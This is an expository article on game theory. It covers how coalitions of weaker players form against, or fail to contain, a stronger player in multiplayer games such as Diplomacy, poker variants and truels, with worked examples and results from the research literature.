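# Coalitions of Weaker Players Against a Stronger One in Multiplayer Games

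## What changes when a game has more than two players

In a game with three or more players, the strongest player can lose to weaker opponents who act together. Game theorists call players who coordinate for a shared gain, openly or tacitly, a coalition. No coalition can form when only two people play, so a program's record at chess or two-player poker is little evidence of how it would do in a game with six or seven players. Game theorists have studied coalitions mathematically, and researchers have tested them with programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy. Political scientists study similar coalitions among states. Some writers on artificial intelligence also rely on weaker players combining when they argue that rival AI systems would hold a dominant one in check.

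### From two players to three

A game is zero-sum if the players' gains and losses always add up to zero. With two players, whatever one wins the other loses, so neither has anything to offer the other. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes chess, Go and poker as purely adversarial settings in which communication has no value.

The central idea for analysing these games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players reach it by picking each option at random a third of the time. Brown and Sandholm (2019), the computer scientists who built the poker program Pluribus, explain that a player who uses an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the rules favour neither side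 or the players take turns on each side. With three or more players, this guarantee no longer holds. A Nash equilibrium does not rule out two players gaining by changing their strategies together.

Suppose three people each put one coin on the table and decide by majority vote who takes the pot. If two of them agree to split it, each gains half a coin and the third loses one. The gains and losses still add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, but two players gain together at the third's expense. The third player needs a partner to avoid the loss, because their vote alone can't change the result.

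Coalitions often form against whoever is ahead or looks strongest, which players call ganging up on the leader. A related effect is kingmaking, in which a player who can no longer win decides by their moves which other player does. For example, suppose three fighters have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. When two of them fight, the weaker drops out and the stronger loses as much strength as the weaker had. If the fighter of strength 3 has to attack first, they will lose either way, but their choice of target decides who wins. Attacking the 5 leaves the 5 with a strength of 2, so the 4 wins. Attacking the 4 leaves the 4 with a strength of 1, so the 5 wins.

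### Six-player poker

Pluribus played no-limit Texas hold'em, the most common form of poker, at tables of six. *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the rules. Every player starts each hand with $10,000. Before any betting, one player must put $50 into the pot (the small blind) and the next must put in $100 (the big blind). Each player receives two private cards, and there are four rounds of betting. The dealer turns up three shared cards before the second round, one before the third and one before the fourth.

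At each turn a player can fold, giving up the hand and any money they have put in the pot; call, matching the largest contribution so far; or raise, putting in more than anyone else has. "No-limit" means that a player can raise by as much as all the money they have left. If everyone but one player folds, that player takes the pot. Otherwise the pot goes to the player with the best five-card hand from their own two cards and the five shared ones, and players who tie for the best hand split it. The blinds then move one seat along.

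Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/game. With a $100 big blind, 1 mbb/game is ten cents a hand, so a player who wins 50 mbb/game makes $5 a hand on average. A player who folded every hand would pay $150 in blinds over six hands, or $25 a hand, and so would lose 250 mbb/game. The equal share, meaning the average result for each player if all are equally good, is zero because the seats rotate and the players' winnings and losses cancel out.

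This format limits what a coalition could do. Every player starts each hand with $10,000, so no one builds up a visible lead for the others to attack. Poker also forbids coalitions as collusion, and Brown and Sandholm told their professionals not to collude.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer's Diplomacy is mainly a game about coalitions. Seven players each control a great power in Europe before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Italy, Austria-Hungary, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres. A player may keep one army or fleet for each centre they control. Russia begins with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve unclaimed. The only element of chance is who plays which power.

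Under *The Rules of Diplomacy* (Renegade Game Studios, 6th ed., 2023), players negotiate for 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may promise, threaten or lie, and no agreement is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and everyone reveals their orders at once, so the orders give no advance warning of a broken promise.

In Diplomacy, allies can combine their strength through the support order. All units are equally strong, only one can occupy a province, and a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a unit can give up its own move to add its strength to another unit's attack or defence, even if that unit belongs to a different player. For example, if a French army in Paris attacks an unsupported German army in Burgundy, the attack fails because each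 side has a strength of one. If an Italian army in Marseilles supports the French attack, the strengths are two against one, and the German army has to retreat or disband. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that support fails if someone attacks the supporting unit. This makes support easy to disrupt, so allies have to plan their orders carefully as well as agree to cooperate.

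In Diplomacy, a player wins outright by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres, which is more than all the other players hold combined. A leader with 17 centres has not yet won, but can have 17 units on the board, as many as the other players can have between them.

Players can also end the game by agreement, and then everyone who still has a centre shares equally in a draw. The 2023 edition adds games with a limit on turns or hours, in which the player with the most centres at the end wins. In those games, holding the leader to 17 centres is not enough to prevent a win. Paquette and colleagues gathered more than 150,000 games that people had played online, and about 60% of them ended in a draw. They describe it as fairly common for the other players to work together against a leader and force a draw. Players also agree to draws for other reasons, so the 60% figure does not measure how often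 that happened.

Researchers work with two forms of Diplomacy. In press Diplomacy, players exchange messages, as Cicero, a program built by Bakhtin and colleagues, did with people in ordinary English. In no-press Diplomacy, players can signal only through their orders. For instance, a player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or reveal hostile plans by where they place an army.

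Diplomacy also has a two-player version, *France vs. Austria*, which *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) covers. It keeps the map, the rules and the target of 18 centres but removes the other five players. It is still a hard game, with an enormous number of possible orders each turn, but it involves no diplomacy because there is no third player who could help either side. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the full game is designed so that no player can win without help from others, and the relation between any two players is often far from zero-sum.

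### How a draw pays

An equal split gives a player with one centre as much as a player with 17. Many researchers instead use sum-of-squares scoring, including Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. Each player's centre count is squared and divided by the total of everyone's squares:

score of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² ÷ (*C*₁² + *C*₂² + … + *C*₇²)

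Suppose three players survive with 17, 9 and 8 centres. The squares are 289, 81 and 64, which add up to 434, so the shares are about 67%, 19% and 15%. If the leader takes one more centre from either of the others, the game ends and the leader scores 100%, leaving the other two with nothing. Both of them therefore have a reason to prevent that, however much they dislike each other.

| Centres at the end | Sum-of-squares shares | Shares if survivors split equally |
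|---|---|---|
| 17, 9, 8 | 67%, 19%, 15% | 33% each |
| 18, 8, 8 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 15, 10, 9 | 55%, 25%, 20% | 33% each |
| 17, 10, 7 | 66%, 23%, 11% | 33% each |
| 17, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 86%, about 3% for each of five, 1% | 14% each |

The third row shows that if each of the two smaller players takes a centre from the leader, one gains about six points and the other about five. Under an equal split, they would gain only by keeping the leader below 18, not by pushing it back. The player with 9 centres may be tempted to take one from the player with 8 instead. The fourth row shows that this gains about four points, but it weakens the only partner who could help contain the leader.

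The last row shows the scoring when the opposition is divided. The leader still has 17 centres but now collects over 85%, and each of the others gets 3% or less. *A New PPSC?*, a post on webDiplomacy, a site where people play the game online, also notes that a large power earns more under this system the more divided its opponents are. Another post there, *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, objects that a 17-centre power can take 85% of the pot without winning, when the rulebook would have given every survivor an equal share. The objection matters for experiments as well as for hobbyists, because sum-of-squares scoring rewards a strong player for getting close to a win and leaves the smallest powers with almost nothing to lose if they let the leader win.

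Whichever method the players use, the shares add up to 100%. Subtracting one seventh from each player's share makes the results sum to zero, so Gray and colleagues can call Diplomacy a seven-player zero-sum game. The equal share of one seventh, or 14.3%, is an average over the seven powers, and some are better to play than others. In the games that Paquette and colleagues collected, Turkey won outright 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%, so a fair test has to rotate each player through the powers. *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on a language model trained to play the game, uses the same 14.3% baseline and also sorts results by whether a power won, finished with the most centres, survived or was eliminated.

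### Two meanings of "prevails"

The claim that the stronger player prevails can mean that this player does better than an equal share, meaning above zero at poker or above 14.3% at Diplomacy. It can also mean that the player beats all the others combined, even when they coordinate as well as they can. The second standard is much harder to meet. A Diplomacy player who won a quarter of their games outright and scored nothing in the rest would average 25%, far above an equal share, but would still lose three games out of four.

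Experiments with programs mostly measure individual playing strength. In the one-against-six test, a common design for Diplomacy, researchers seat one copy of a program with six copies of another and compare the lone program's average score with an equal share, 14.3%. The six copies play alike, but each plays to raise its own score rather than to bring down the lone program. A high score is therefore good evidence that the lone program is the better player, but much weaker evidence that it would survive six opponents who had agreed to stop it.

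Weaker players may be unable to combine against a leader because the rules forbid it, as in poker, or because they have no way to agree on a plan. Even when they can combine, they may choose not to. Holding a leader back uses up units and turns, so each member of the coalition would rather leave it to the others. A member might also do better by taking from a partner.

The strong player can also look for allies, since a unit can support the leader's attack as well as an attack on the leader. *Scoring Draws*, an essay by a Diplomacy player, describes a game in which Germany, Italy, Austria, Russia and Turkey held a line against France. Italy finished with six centres and Russia with two, but the writer thought all five had been in exactly the same position, because each could either help hold the line or throw the game to France, so France needed only one of them to change sides.

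## What game theory guarantees a player when the others combine

The guarantee that protects an equilibrium player against one opponent fails against two, but for small games researchers can still calculate how much a perfectly coordinated pair could take from a perfect opponent. In some cases the pair still loses because the lone player's seat is so good. In others the pair takes almost all of the lone player's compulsory stake on every hand.

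### Why equilibrium play is safe against one opponent

Suppose Alice and Bob play a zero-sum game and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. By definition, Bob cannot raise his average result by changing his strategy alone. Whatever Bob fails to gain, Alice does not lose, so no change by Bob can push Alice below her equilibrium result. Write *u* for Alice's average result, *x*ₑ and *y*ₑ for the equilibrium strategies, and *y* for anything else Bob might do:

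*u*(*x*ₑ, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*ₑ, *y*ₑ)

John von Neumann proved that this is also the best guarantee Alice can have (recounted in Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018, *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*). The guaranteed amount is the value of the game, which is zero when the game is fair.

A strategy that guarantees a player will not lose on average does not always make a profit. In rock-paper-scissors, if Alice picks at random, she wins, loses and ties equally often whatever Bob does, even if he plays rock every time. Brown and Sandholm point out that in more complex games, an opponent who makes mistakes will lose on average to a player using an equilibrium strategy.

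Alice also doesn't need to know which equilibrium Bob has in mind, because in a two-player zero-sum game any of her equilibrium strategies forms an equilibrium with any of his.

When a third player, Carol, joins the game, Bob's failure to gain no longer protects Alice, because a change of strategy that earns him nothing can still move money from Alice to Carol. Bob and Carol can also change their strategies together, like the two voters who split the pot.

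The game is still zero-sum, but that doesn't help Alice. Ganzfried and colleagues note that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a player who makes no moves and loses whatever the others win. In one of their two-player games, a husband and wife separately choose opera or football. If they choose the same, one gets 3 and the other gets 2, and otherwise both get nothing. An added third player would lose 5 every time the couple chose the same and could not prevent it.

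### The Lemonade Stand game

Equilibrium play can also fail when nobody is trying to combine. In the Lemonade Stand game, which Brown and Sandholm use as an example, three players simultaneously pick points on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. They are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced. Rotating the whole arrangement gives another equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each follow a different one may not end up evenly spaced.

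Positions on the ring can be numbered like a clock face. Alice works out that 12, 4 and 8 o'clock is an equilibrium and takes 12. Bob finds the equilibrium at 1, 5 and 9 and takes 1. Carol finds the one at 2, 6 and 10 and takes 10. Each has correctly played one part of a different equilibrium, but Alice is only one hour from Bob and two hours from Carol, when even spacing would have given her four hours on each side. She would now do better by moving to half past five.

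To do well at the Lemonade Stand game, a player has to predict what the others will do. Eight programs competed in a 2011 tournament of the game. To explain which strategies won, Littman and co-authors used a model that estimates how deeply the other programs reason about their opponents.

### A pair with a secret coin

In the three-player majority game, two players can take money from the third however the third plays. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used a majority game in the 1940s to show how different three-player games are from two-player ones. In the version in *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the three players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time. If all three choose the same number, nobody wins anything. Otherwise, the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1.

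In one equilibrium, all three players flip their own coins. Alice is then the odd one out a quarter of the time and in a majority of two half the time, so she averages −1/4 + 1/4 = 0.

Suppose instead that Bob and Carol flip one coin that Alice cannot see, and both choose whatever it shows. Alice gets 0 if she matches them and loses 1 if she doesn't.

| Alice's choice | Coin shows 0 | Coin shows 1 | Alice's average |
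|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1/2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1/2 |

Mixing the two choices does not help Alice. If she picks 0 with probability *p*, she misses with probability *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is always 1/2. Bob and Carol gain 1/4 each per round. Watching earlier rounds does not help her either, because each flip is independent of the previous ones.

If Alice chooses her number by flipping a coin, Bob and Carol cannot push her average payoff any lower than −1/2. When they choose the same number, she loses 1/2 on average. When they choose different numbers, she is always in the majority and gains 1/2. The most she can guarantee herself is therefore −1/2.

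Bob and Carol need both the agreement and the secrecy. If Alice could see the coin, she would match it every time and lose nothing. If Bob and Carol flipped separate coins, they would disagree half the time, and Alice's gains in those rounds would cancel her losses in the others. Ge and colleagues show that whenever Bob and Carol randomise separately, Alice can average at least 0 if she knows the probabilities they are using.

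Without a shared coin, Alice breaks even if she knows how the pair will play, but they can take 1/2 a round from her if they know how she will play. With the shared coin, they take 1/2 a round even if she knows their plan.

### When a player can still secure an equal share

Ge and colleagues asked when a player can still count on an equal share in symmetric games, where payoffs depend on what the players choose and not on who they are. Most games with unequal seats become symmetric if the players draw their seats at random. Ge and colleagues found that a player can secure an equal share by learning the opponents' strategy, provided the opponents all use the same one and change it only slowly.

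If every opponent uses the same strategy, the player can copy it and, by symmetry, average an equal share. The best reply to that strategy must do at least as well. But the player has to know the strategy to copy it or reply to it.

The minority game reverses the payoffs of the majority game, so the odd one out gains 1 and the other two lose 1/2 each. If Bob and Carol use different strategies, with Bob always playing 0 and Carol always playing 1, Alice matches one of them whatever she plays and loses 1/2 every round. This happens even if Bob and Carol have no secret or agreement and Alice knows exactly what they will play. She can only choose which of them loses with her and which gains 1, so she is a kingmaker.

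The majority game shows what happens when the opponents share a strategy but can change it. Suppose Bob and Carol know how likely Alice is to pick each number, and both pick the one she is less likely to pick. If she plays 0 with a probability *β* above 1/2, they both play 1 and she loses *β* on average. If *β* is 1/2 or less, they both play 0 and she loses 1 − *β* on average. She does best by playing each number with probability 1/2, which gives her an average loss of 1/2.

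How well a player can do between these extremes depends on how fast the opponents change their play. Ge and colleagues measure this by taking the largest change in the payoff of any of the player's options from each round to the next, and adding these changes up over all *T* rounds. The total is *V*, with payoffs between −1 and 1.

- If the opponents never change, the player can use Hedge, an algorithm that shifts its choices towards those that would have paid best so far. Any shortfall from an equal share then shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*.
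- If the opponents change slowly, a modified version of Hedge has a shortfall that shrinks roughly in proportion to the cube root of *V*/*T*. It is measured against the best possible reply in each round, which always earns at least an equal share.
- If they change at a moderate rate, the player may do better by repeating whatever one opponent did in the previous round. The average loss is then at most (*V* + 1)/*T*. With *V* = 50 over 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.05 a round.

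Ge and colleagues argue that players on a large gaming site roughly meet these conditions. If a site draws the players for each table at random from a pool of *N* people, facing *n* − 1 of them is almost the same as facing *n* − 1 copies of the pool's average player. The average payoffs differ by at most 2(*n* − 2)²/*N*, which is 0.0032 for a six-player table drawn from 10,000 people. A pool that large is also unlikely to adapt quickly to one player. But the argument relies on random seating, so it does not cover friends who arrange to sit at the same table.

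Ge and colleagues also tested self-play, a common method that trains a program against copies of itself. A program trained this way from scratch learns nothing about the strategies its real opponents use. In their majority game, both opponents chose 1 with probability 0.51 and 0 with probability 0.49. Always playing 1 earned about 0.01 a round, and always playing 0 lost about 0.01. Hedge settled on 1 in all 100 runs. Self-play settled on 0 in 42% to 52% of runs, depending on the version, even when training started from a copy of the opponents' strategy.

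Self-play lost by much more in a 30-player game with three options, A, B and C. C is the weakest option when more than a fifth of the players choose A, and the strongest otherwise. The opponents chose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%. Self-play settled on C, which is an equilibrium if everyone plays it, and lost 12.67 a round against these opponents. Hedge chose B and gained 1.

These results show that self-play can fail, but not how often it would fail in ordinary games. Ge and colleagues designed the 30-player game to make self-play fail, and they left out the look-ahead search that real game programs do during play. Brown and Sandholm had already noted that it is easy to build toy games where self-play fails, and that it has done reasonably well in some larger ones. In the majority game, two opponents who knew Hedge's final strategy could also make it lose 1 every round.

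### The team value

In the majority game, Bob and Carol can guarantee themselves a combined gain of 1/2 a round. This is the team value of the game, meaning the average gain that players acting as one team can guarantee against an opponent who plays as well as possible:

*V*ₜ = max over *μ* of ( min over *y* of *u*ₜ(*μ*, *y*) )

Here *μ* is the team's joint plan, *y* is the lone player's strategy, and *u*ₜ is the team's combined average winnings. The team chooses the plan with the best worst case.

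*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) traces this line of work to a 1997 paper by Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) distinguishes a team whose members randomise separately from one whose members can correlate their choices, as Bob and Carol do with their coin. In the majority game, the team value is 0 if the pair randomise separately and 1/2 if they share a coin.

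Partners who share a plan in this way act like a single player, so they and the lone player are in a two-player zero-sum game. Von Neumann's theorem then guarantees the lone player an average of at least −*V*ₜ, where *V*ₜ is the team value. If the team value is zero or negative, a perfect player at least breaks even on average against everyone else combined, but if it is positive, a perfect player loses on average to a perfect team.

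### Team values in Kuhn and Leduc poker

*Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021) calculates team values for two partners against a lone player in several small games. The partners could agree on tactics and secretly draw a joint plan before each hand, but during play they could communicate only through their bets. Partners who could also secretly signal their cards would do at least as well, since they could ignore the signals.

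Kuhn poker is one of the simplest forms of poker. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a small deck in which every card is different. The players then act in turn, and each can check, which adds nothing to the pot, or bet one more chip. After someone bets, each of the others must call or fold. There are no raises, and the highest card among the players who haven't folded wins the pot.

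Leduc poker adds a second round of betting, and its deck has several cards of each rank. Each player puts in one chip, receives a private card and bets. The dealer then turns up one shared card, and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and if no one matches it, the highest card wins. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, and the rules limit the number of raises in each round.

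The table shows the partners' combined winnings in chips per hand. The lone player loses when the number is positive and still profits when it is negative.

| Game | Lone player acts first | Lone player acts second | Lone player acts last | Average of the three seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 3 cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kuhn, 4 cards | 0.038 | 0.027 | −0.042 | 0.008 |
| Kuhn, 12 cards | 0.066 | 0.038 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
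| Leduc, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.277 | 0.345 | 0.293 | 0.305 |
| Leduc, 4 ranks, 1 raise | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Leduc, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.836 | 0.971 | 0.836 | 0.881 |

The zeros in the first row follow from a simple strategy, which is to call any bet with the top card and otherwise check or fold. With three cards and three players, someone always holds the top card. A lone player who uses this strategy wins at least two chips a third of the time and loses one chip the rest of the time, so they average at least zero. If both partners use it, one of them holds the top card two-thirds of the time. The pair then wins at least one chip overall, and it loses two chips the rest of the time, so it also averages at least zero. Neither side can therefore average more than zero if the other plays this way.

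With four or twelve cards, the lone player makes a profit when acting last, probably because they see what both partners do before deciding. In the four-card game, acting last is profitable even when nobody colludes. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes a family of equilibria in which the last player earns between 1/24 and 5/96 of a chip per hand, or 0.042 to 0.052. The best colluding pair can only hold that player to 1/24, the bottom of this range.

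Collusion hurts a player slightly more in the other seats. In the equilibria, the first player loses between 0.021 and 0.031 chips per hand and the second loses 0.021. Against a colluding pair, these losses rise to 0.038 and 0.027. If the players rotate seats, a perfect player facing a colluding pair at four-card Kuhn loses less than 0.01 chips per hand on average.

In these equilibria, the second player can also hurt the first without changing its own result. If it bluffs more often with the two lowest cards, up to 1/96 of a chip per hand moves from the first player to the last. The first player's loss can grow by half, from 1/48 to 1/32, while all three players remain in equilibrium. The players can also choose strategies from different equilibria in the family, and Szafron and colleagues give an example in which this lowers the second player's result by up to 1/96 of a chip per hand.

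An equilibrium strategy can still work well against players who aren't colluding. Ganzfried and colleagues tested one from this family against ten programs from a class project. Every group of three programs played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six possible seating orders. The equilibrium program had the highest total, about 281,000, compared with about 254,000 for the best student program. They note that theory doesn't guarantee this result, and they did not test the program against a colluding pair.

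The lone player does much worse in Leduc poker, losing in every seat in all three versions. In the version with two ranks and two raises, they lose 0.836 chips per hand when acting first or last, and 0.971 when acting second. A player who never puts in more than the opening stake loses at most one chip per hand, so perfect play in the second seat is barely better than giving up every hand. Allowing two raises may make it easier for the partners to squeeze the lone player, but this version also has the fewest ranks, so it's impossible to separate the two effects from these figures.

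Acting last is not always an advantage. In liar's dice, players take turns either raising the previous claim about the hidden dice or challenging it. Farina and colleagues found that with three-sided dice, the lone player loses nothing when bidding first, but loses 0.256 points a game when bidding second and 0.284 when bidding last. These losses are large because the winner of a challenge gains only 1 point.

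The partners can get most of these gains with a simple scheme. Farina and colleagues studied teams that choose at random among a few plans, each of which fixes one partner's play completely and lets the other's include some randomness. In three-rank Leduc with the lone player acting last, teams got 63% of the maximum with a single plan and 96% with a choice of three. In the two-rank version, they got 29% with a single plan and 84% by choosing secretly between two. As in the majority game, much of the gain comes from partners randomising together so that the opponent can't predict them.

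### Larger games

All these games are tiny compared with ordinary poker. The largest game that Farina and colleagues tried, liar's dice with four-sided dice, has about 262,000 possible endings, and their program did not finish within its six-hour limit when the lone player acted second or last. Three-player limit hold'em, which restricts how much players can bet, has about 5 × 10¹⁷ distinct decision situations, according to Szafron and colleagues.

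Algorithms for this problem have become faster. Zhang, An and Černý (2020), in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*, report one that is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones and also works with four or more players. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm*, replace the partners with a single coordinator who decides for each of them in turn, so that standard methods for two-player games apply. They report speed-ups of 168 to 694 times on versions of Kuhn and Leduc poker, and say they are the first to solve a five-player case.

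*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* notes that finding the best strategy for a team whose members randomise separately is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the games grow. According to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025), the problem remains hard in games played over several turns, even when the team plans together beforehand.

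The toy results are also a poor basis for guessing the team value of a full poker game. The lone player's loss in the last seat differs almost tenfold between two versions of Leduc poker, from 0.085 to 0.836. A six-player table adds three potential partners, and deeper stacks of chips give the partners more ways to pressure the lone player.

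## Why coalitions against the strongest form, and why they fail

The team value assumes that partners agree on a plan and keep to it. But in most games, players decide for themselves whether to join a coalition, whom to attack and when to stop. Game theorists have studied these choices in games small enough to solve by hand. The strongest player does worst in some of these games and best in others, and small changes in the rules can reverse the result.

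### The three-way duel

Alice, Bob and Carol take turns shooting, in that order, until only one is alive. Alice hits her target a third of the time, Bob hits two-thirds of the time, and Carol never misses. Anyone may miss on purpose.

Game theorists call a three-way duel a truel. According to *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, puzzle books were printing versions of it by 1937. The economist Martin Shubik used it in *Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?* (1954) to ask what sort of person is most likely to survive when everyone acts alone. He applied it to elections and relations between countries, and argued that a weak country can benefit from a conflict between two stronger ones. Marc Kilgour began the general mathematical analysis in the 1970s, and he and the political scientist Steven Brams surveyed the variants in *The Truel* (1997).

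The game can be solved by working backwards from the duel between the last two players. A player with hit rate *a* who fires first against a player with hit rate *b* wins with probability *a* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *ab*). If Alice fires first against Bob, she wins 3/7 of the time. Against Carol she gets only one shot, so she wins 1/3 of the time.

If all three are alive on Carol's turn, she shoots Bob, because she would rather face Alice's next shot than his. Bob therefore has to fire at Carol on his turn. If he shoots Alice or holds back, Carol kills him.

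Alice has three options on the first turn:

- If she fires at Bob and hits, Carol kills her.
- If she fires at Carol and hits, Bob gets the first shot in the duel that follows, and Alice wins 1/7 of the time.
- If she misses on purpose, Bob fires at Carol. He hits two-thirds of the time, and Alice then gets the first shot against him. Otherwise Carol kills Bob, and Alice gets one shot at Carol.

Missing on purpose gives Alice a 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63 chance of surviving, or about 40%. *Quantum two and three person duels* gives the same figure, along with 59/189 (31%) for firing at Carol and 50/189 (26%) for firing at Bob. When Alice misses on purpose, Bob survives 24/63 of the time (38%), and Carol, the best shot, survives least often, at 14/63 (22%).

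Alice and Bob have made no agreement. Bob attacks Carol because she would otherwise kill him, and Alice does better by leaving the attack to him. Political scientists call this buck-passing when states do it.

Carol's poor result depends heavily on the firing order. If she fires before Bob, she kills him on her first turn, and Alice then has one shot at her. Carol's chance of surviving rises from 22% to 67%.

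In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral remove the effect of a fixed order by choosing the next shooter at random. Their example uses hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Each player does best by aiming at the better of the two opponents, so the two weaker players both aim at the strongest. The hit rates add up to 2.3, so the strongest player makes the first hit with probability 1/2.3, then wins the duel against the weakest with probability 1/1.5. This gives the strongest a 29% chance of surviving, compared with 35% for the middle player and 36% for the weakest.

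If everyone chose targets at random, each player's chance of surviving would be proportional to their hit rate, and the strongest would survive 43% of the time. In this example, ganging up lowers the strongest player's chance by about 14 percentage points.

When the firing order is random, the strongest player does not usually do worst. Amengual and Toral gave the strongest player perfect aim and varied the other two hit rates, and the strongest was the most likely to win over a larger part of the range than either of the others. In their league, where players with hit rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 met in every possible group of three, those with the highest hit rates won most often. But when the weakest player in each group always fired first and the strongest last, the most successful players had a hit rate of about 0.55.

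### Three weak players against a strong one

In *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024) calculated the best play in a duel between four players with hit rates of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70. They fire repeatedly in that order, and nobody may hold fire. The three weak players all aim at the strongest, who aims at the second strongest. The table shows how often each player is the sole survivor.

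| Who fires first | Hit rate 0.05 | Hit rate 0.10 | Hit rate 0.15 | Hit rate 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.05 player | 18% | 20% | 13% | 49% |
| The 0.10 player | 18% | 19% | 12% | 51% |
| The 0.15 player | 16% | 18% | 9% | 57% |
| The 0.70 player | 14% | 15% | 4% | 67% |

The strongest player has the best chance of surviving in every row. Even in the first row, where all three opponents fire before the strongest can reply, the strongest survives slightly less than half the time, compared with an equal share of 25%.

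The chance that at least one of the weak players in this duel hits the strongest player before that player first shoots is only 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 27%, whereas Bob alone had a 67% chance of hitting Carol.

The coalition does lower the strongest player's chance of survival, which is easiest to see if the next shooter is chosen at random. If everyone also picked targets at random, the strongest would survive 70% of the time. If the players aimed as they do in the table, the strongest would have to make all three hits to survive, with probability 0.70/1.00 × 0.70/0.85 × 0.70/0.75, or about 54%. That is a loss of 16 points, close to the 14 points in the three-player example, but this player started with a far larger advantage.

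The rule against holding fire also matters, because Alice did best by leaving the shooting to Bob and the weak players here cannot do that. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias leave the version without this rule to future work, so their result does not show whether all three would choose to fire at the strongest if they could hold back.

They also warn that duels in which all the weak players combine are a small and unrepresentative subset. In another of their examples, the players have hit rates of 0.75, 0.25, 1.00 and 0.50. Only the 0.25 player fires at the player who never misses. The 0.75 player fires at the 0.50 player, who fires at the 0.25 player. Each player aims at whoever threatens the opponent they would most like to keep alive.

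Amengual and Toral found that the most successful hit rate was about 0.45 with four players and fell further as more joined. But their simulations had every player aim at the strongest opponent, and the four-player examples show that this is not always the best play.

### Whom would they turn on next?

A weaker player may gain nothing by removing the strongest if someone else becomes more dangerous as a result. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias give an example with hit rates of 0.70, 1, 1 and 0.50, in which the 0.70 player fires first. If that player kills one of the two perfect shots, the other fires next and kills the 0.70 player, who is now the strongest opponent left. The 0.70 player does better by firing at the weakest player, so that the two perfect shots fight each other, and then has a 66% chance of winning.

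The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a general theory on this idea in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, each member of a group has some power. Under majority rule, any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can remove the rest. Removed members never return, and no one can make binding promises about their future actions.

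Acemoglu and his co-authors call a coalition self-enforcing if no smaller group within it is both able to take over and self-enforcing itself. Since a single player is self-enforcing, a coalition of two players with unequal power is not, because the stronger one will remove the weaker.

Suppose players A, B and C have powers of 6, 8 and 10. A and B could remove C, since they hold 14 of the 24 units of power. But B would then remove A, so A refuses to join. In every other pair, the stronger player would also remove the weaker one afterward, so all three players stay, including the strongest.

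Suppose a fourth player with a power of 20 joins three players with powers of 6, 8 and 10. The three weaker players hold 24 units between them, so they can remove the newcomer. They do so because their group of three is self-enforcing, which means they can trust the arrangement afterwards.

If the three weaker players have powers of 5, 6 and 13 instead, they still hold 24 units against the strongest player's 20. But with the 20 gone, the 13 would outweigh the 5 and the 6 together and remove them both. The two weakest players need the 20 as protection against the 13, so they leave it alone. No other coalition holds together either, so all four players stay in the game.

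The opposition has the same total power in both cases. The strongest player survives because that power is divided unevenly among the others.

Under the same rules, if the players are all nearly equal, groups of one, three or seven are self-enforcing, but groups of two, four, five or six are not. A group of four breaks up because any three members can remove the fourth and then hold together.

The theory makes the strong assumptions that everyone knows how powerful everyone else is and that players can be removed without any loss. The fear of being removed next would also matter less if the player with power 13 could make an enforceable promise or wanted to protect a reputation for keeping its word.

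Strong players can also combine against weak ones. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* describes an equilibrium in which the two better shots hold fire and leave the shooting to the weakest player. If all three hold fire in a row, the game ends and nobody wins anything, so the weakest player has to shoot at someone, and sometimes picks the middle player. The strongest player then has the best chance of surviving. This works only if the two better shots act before the weakest, and the same game has another equilibrium in which the two better shots shoot at each other.

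### Partners who can't trust each other

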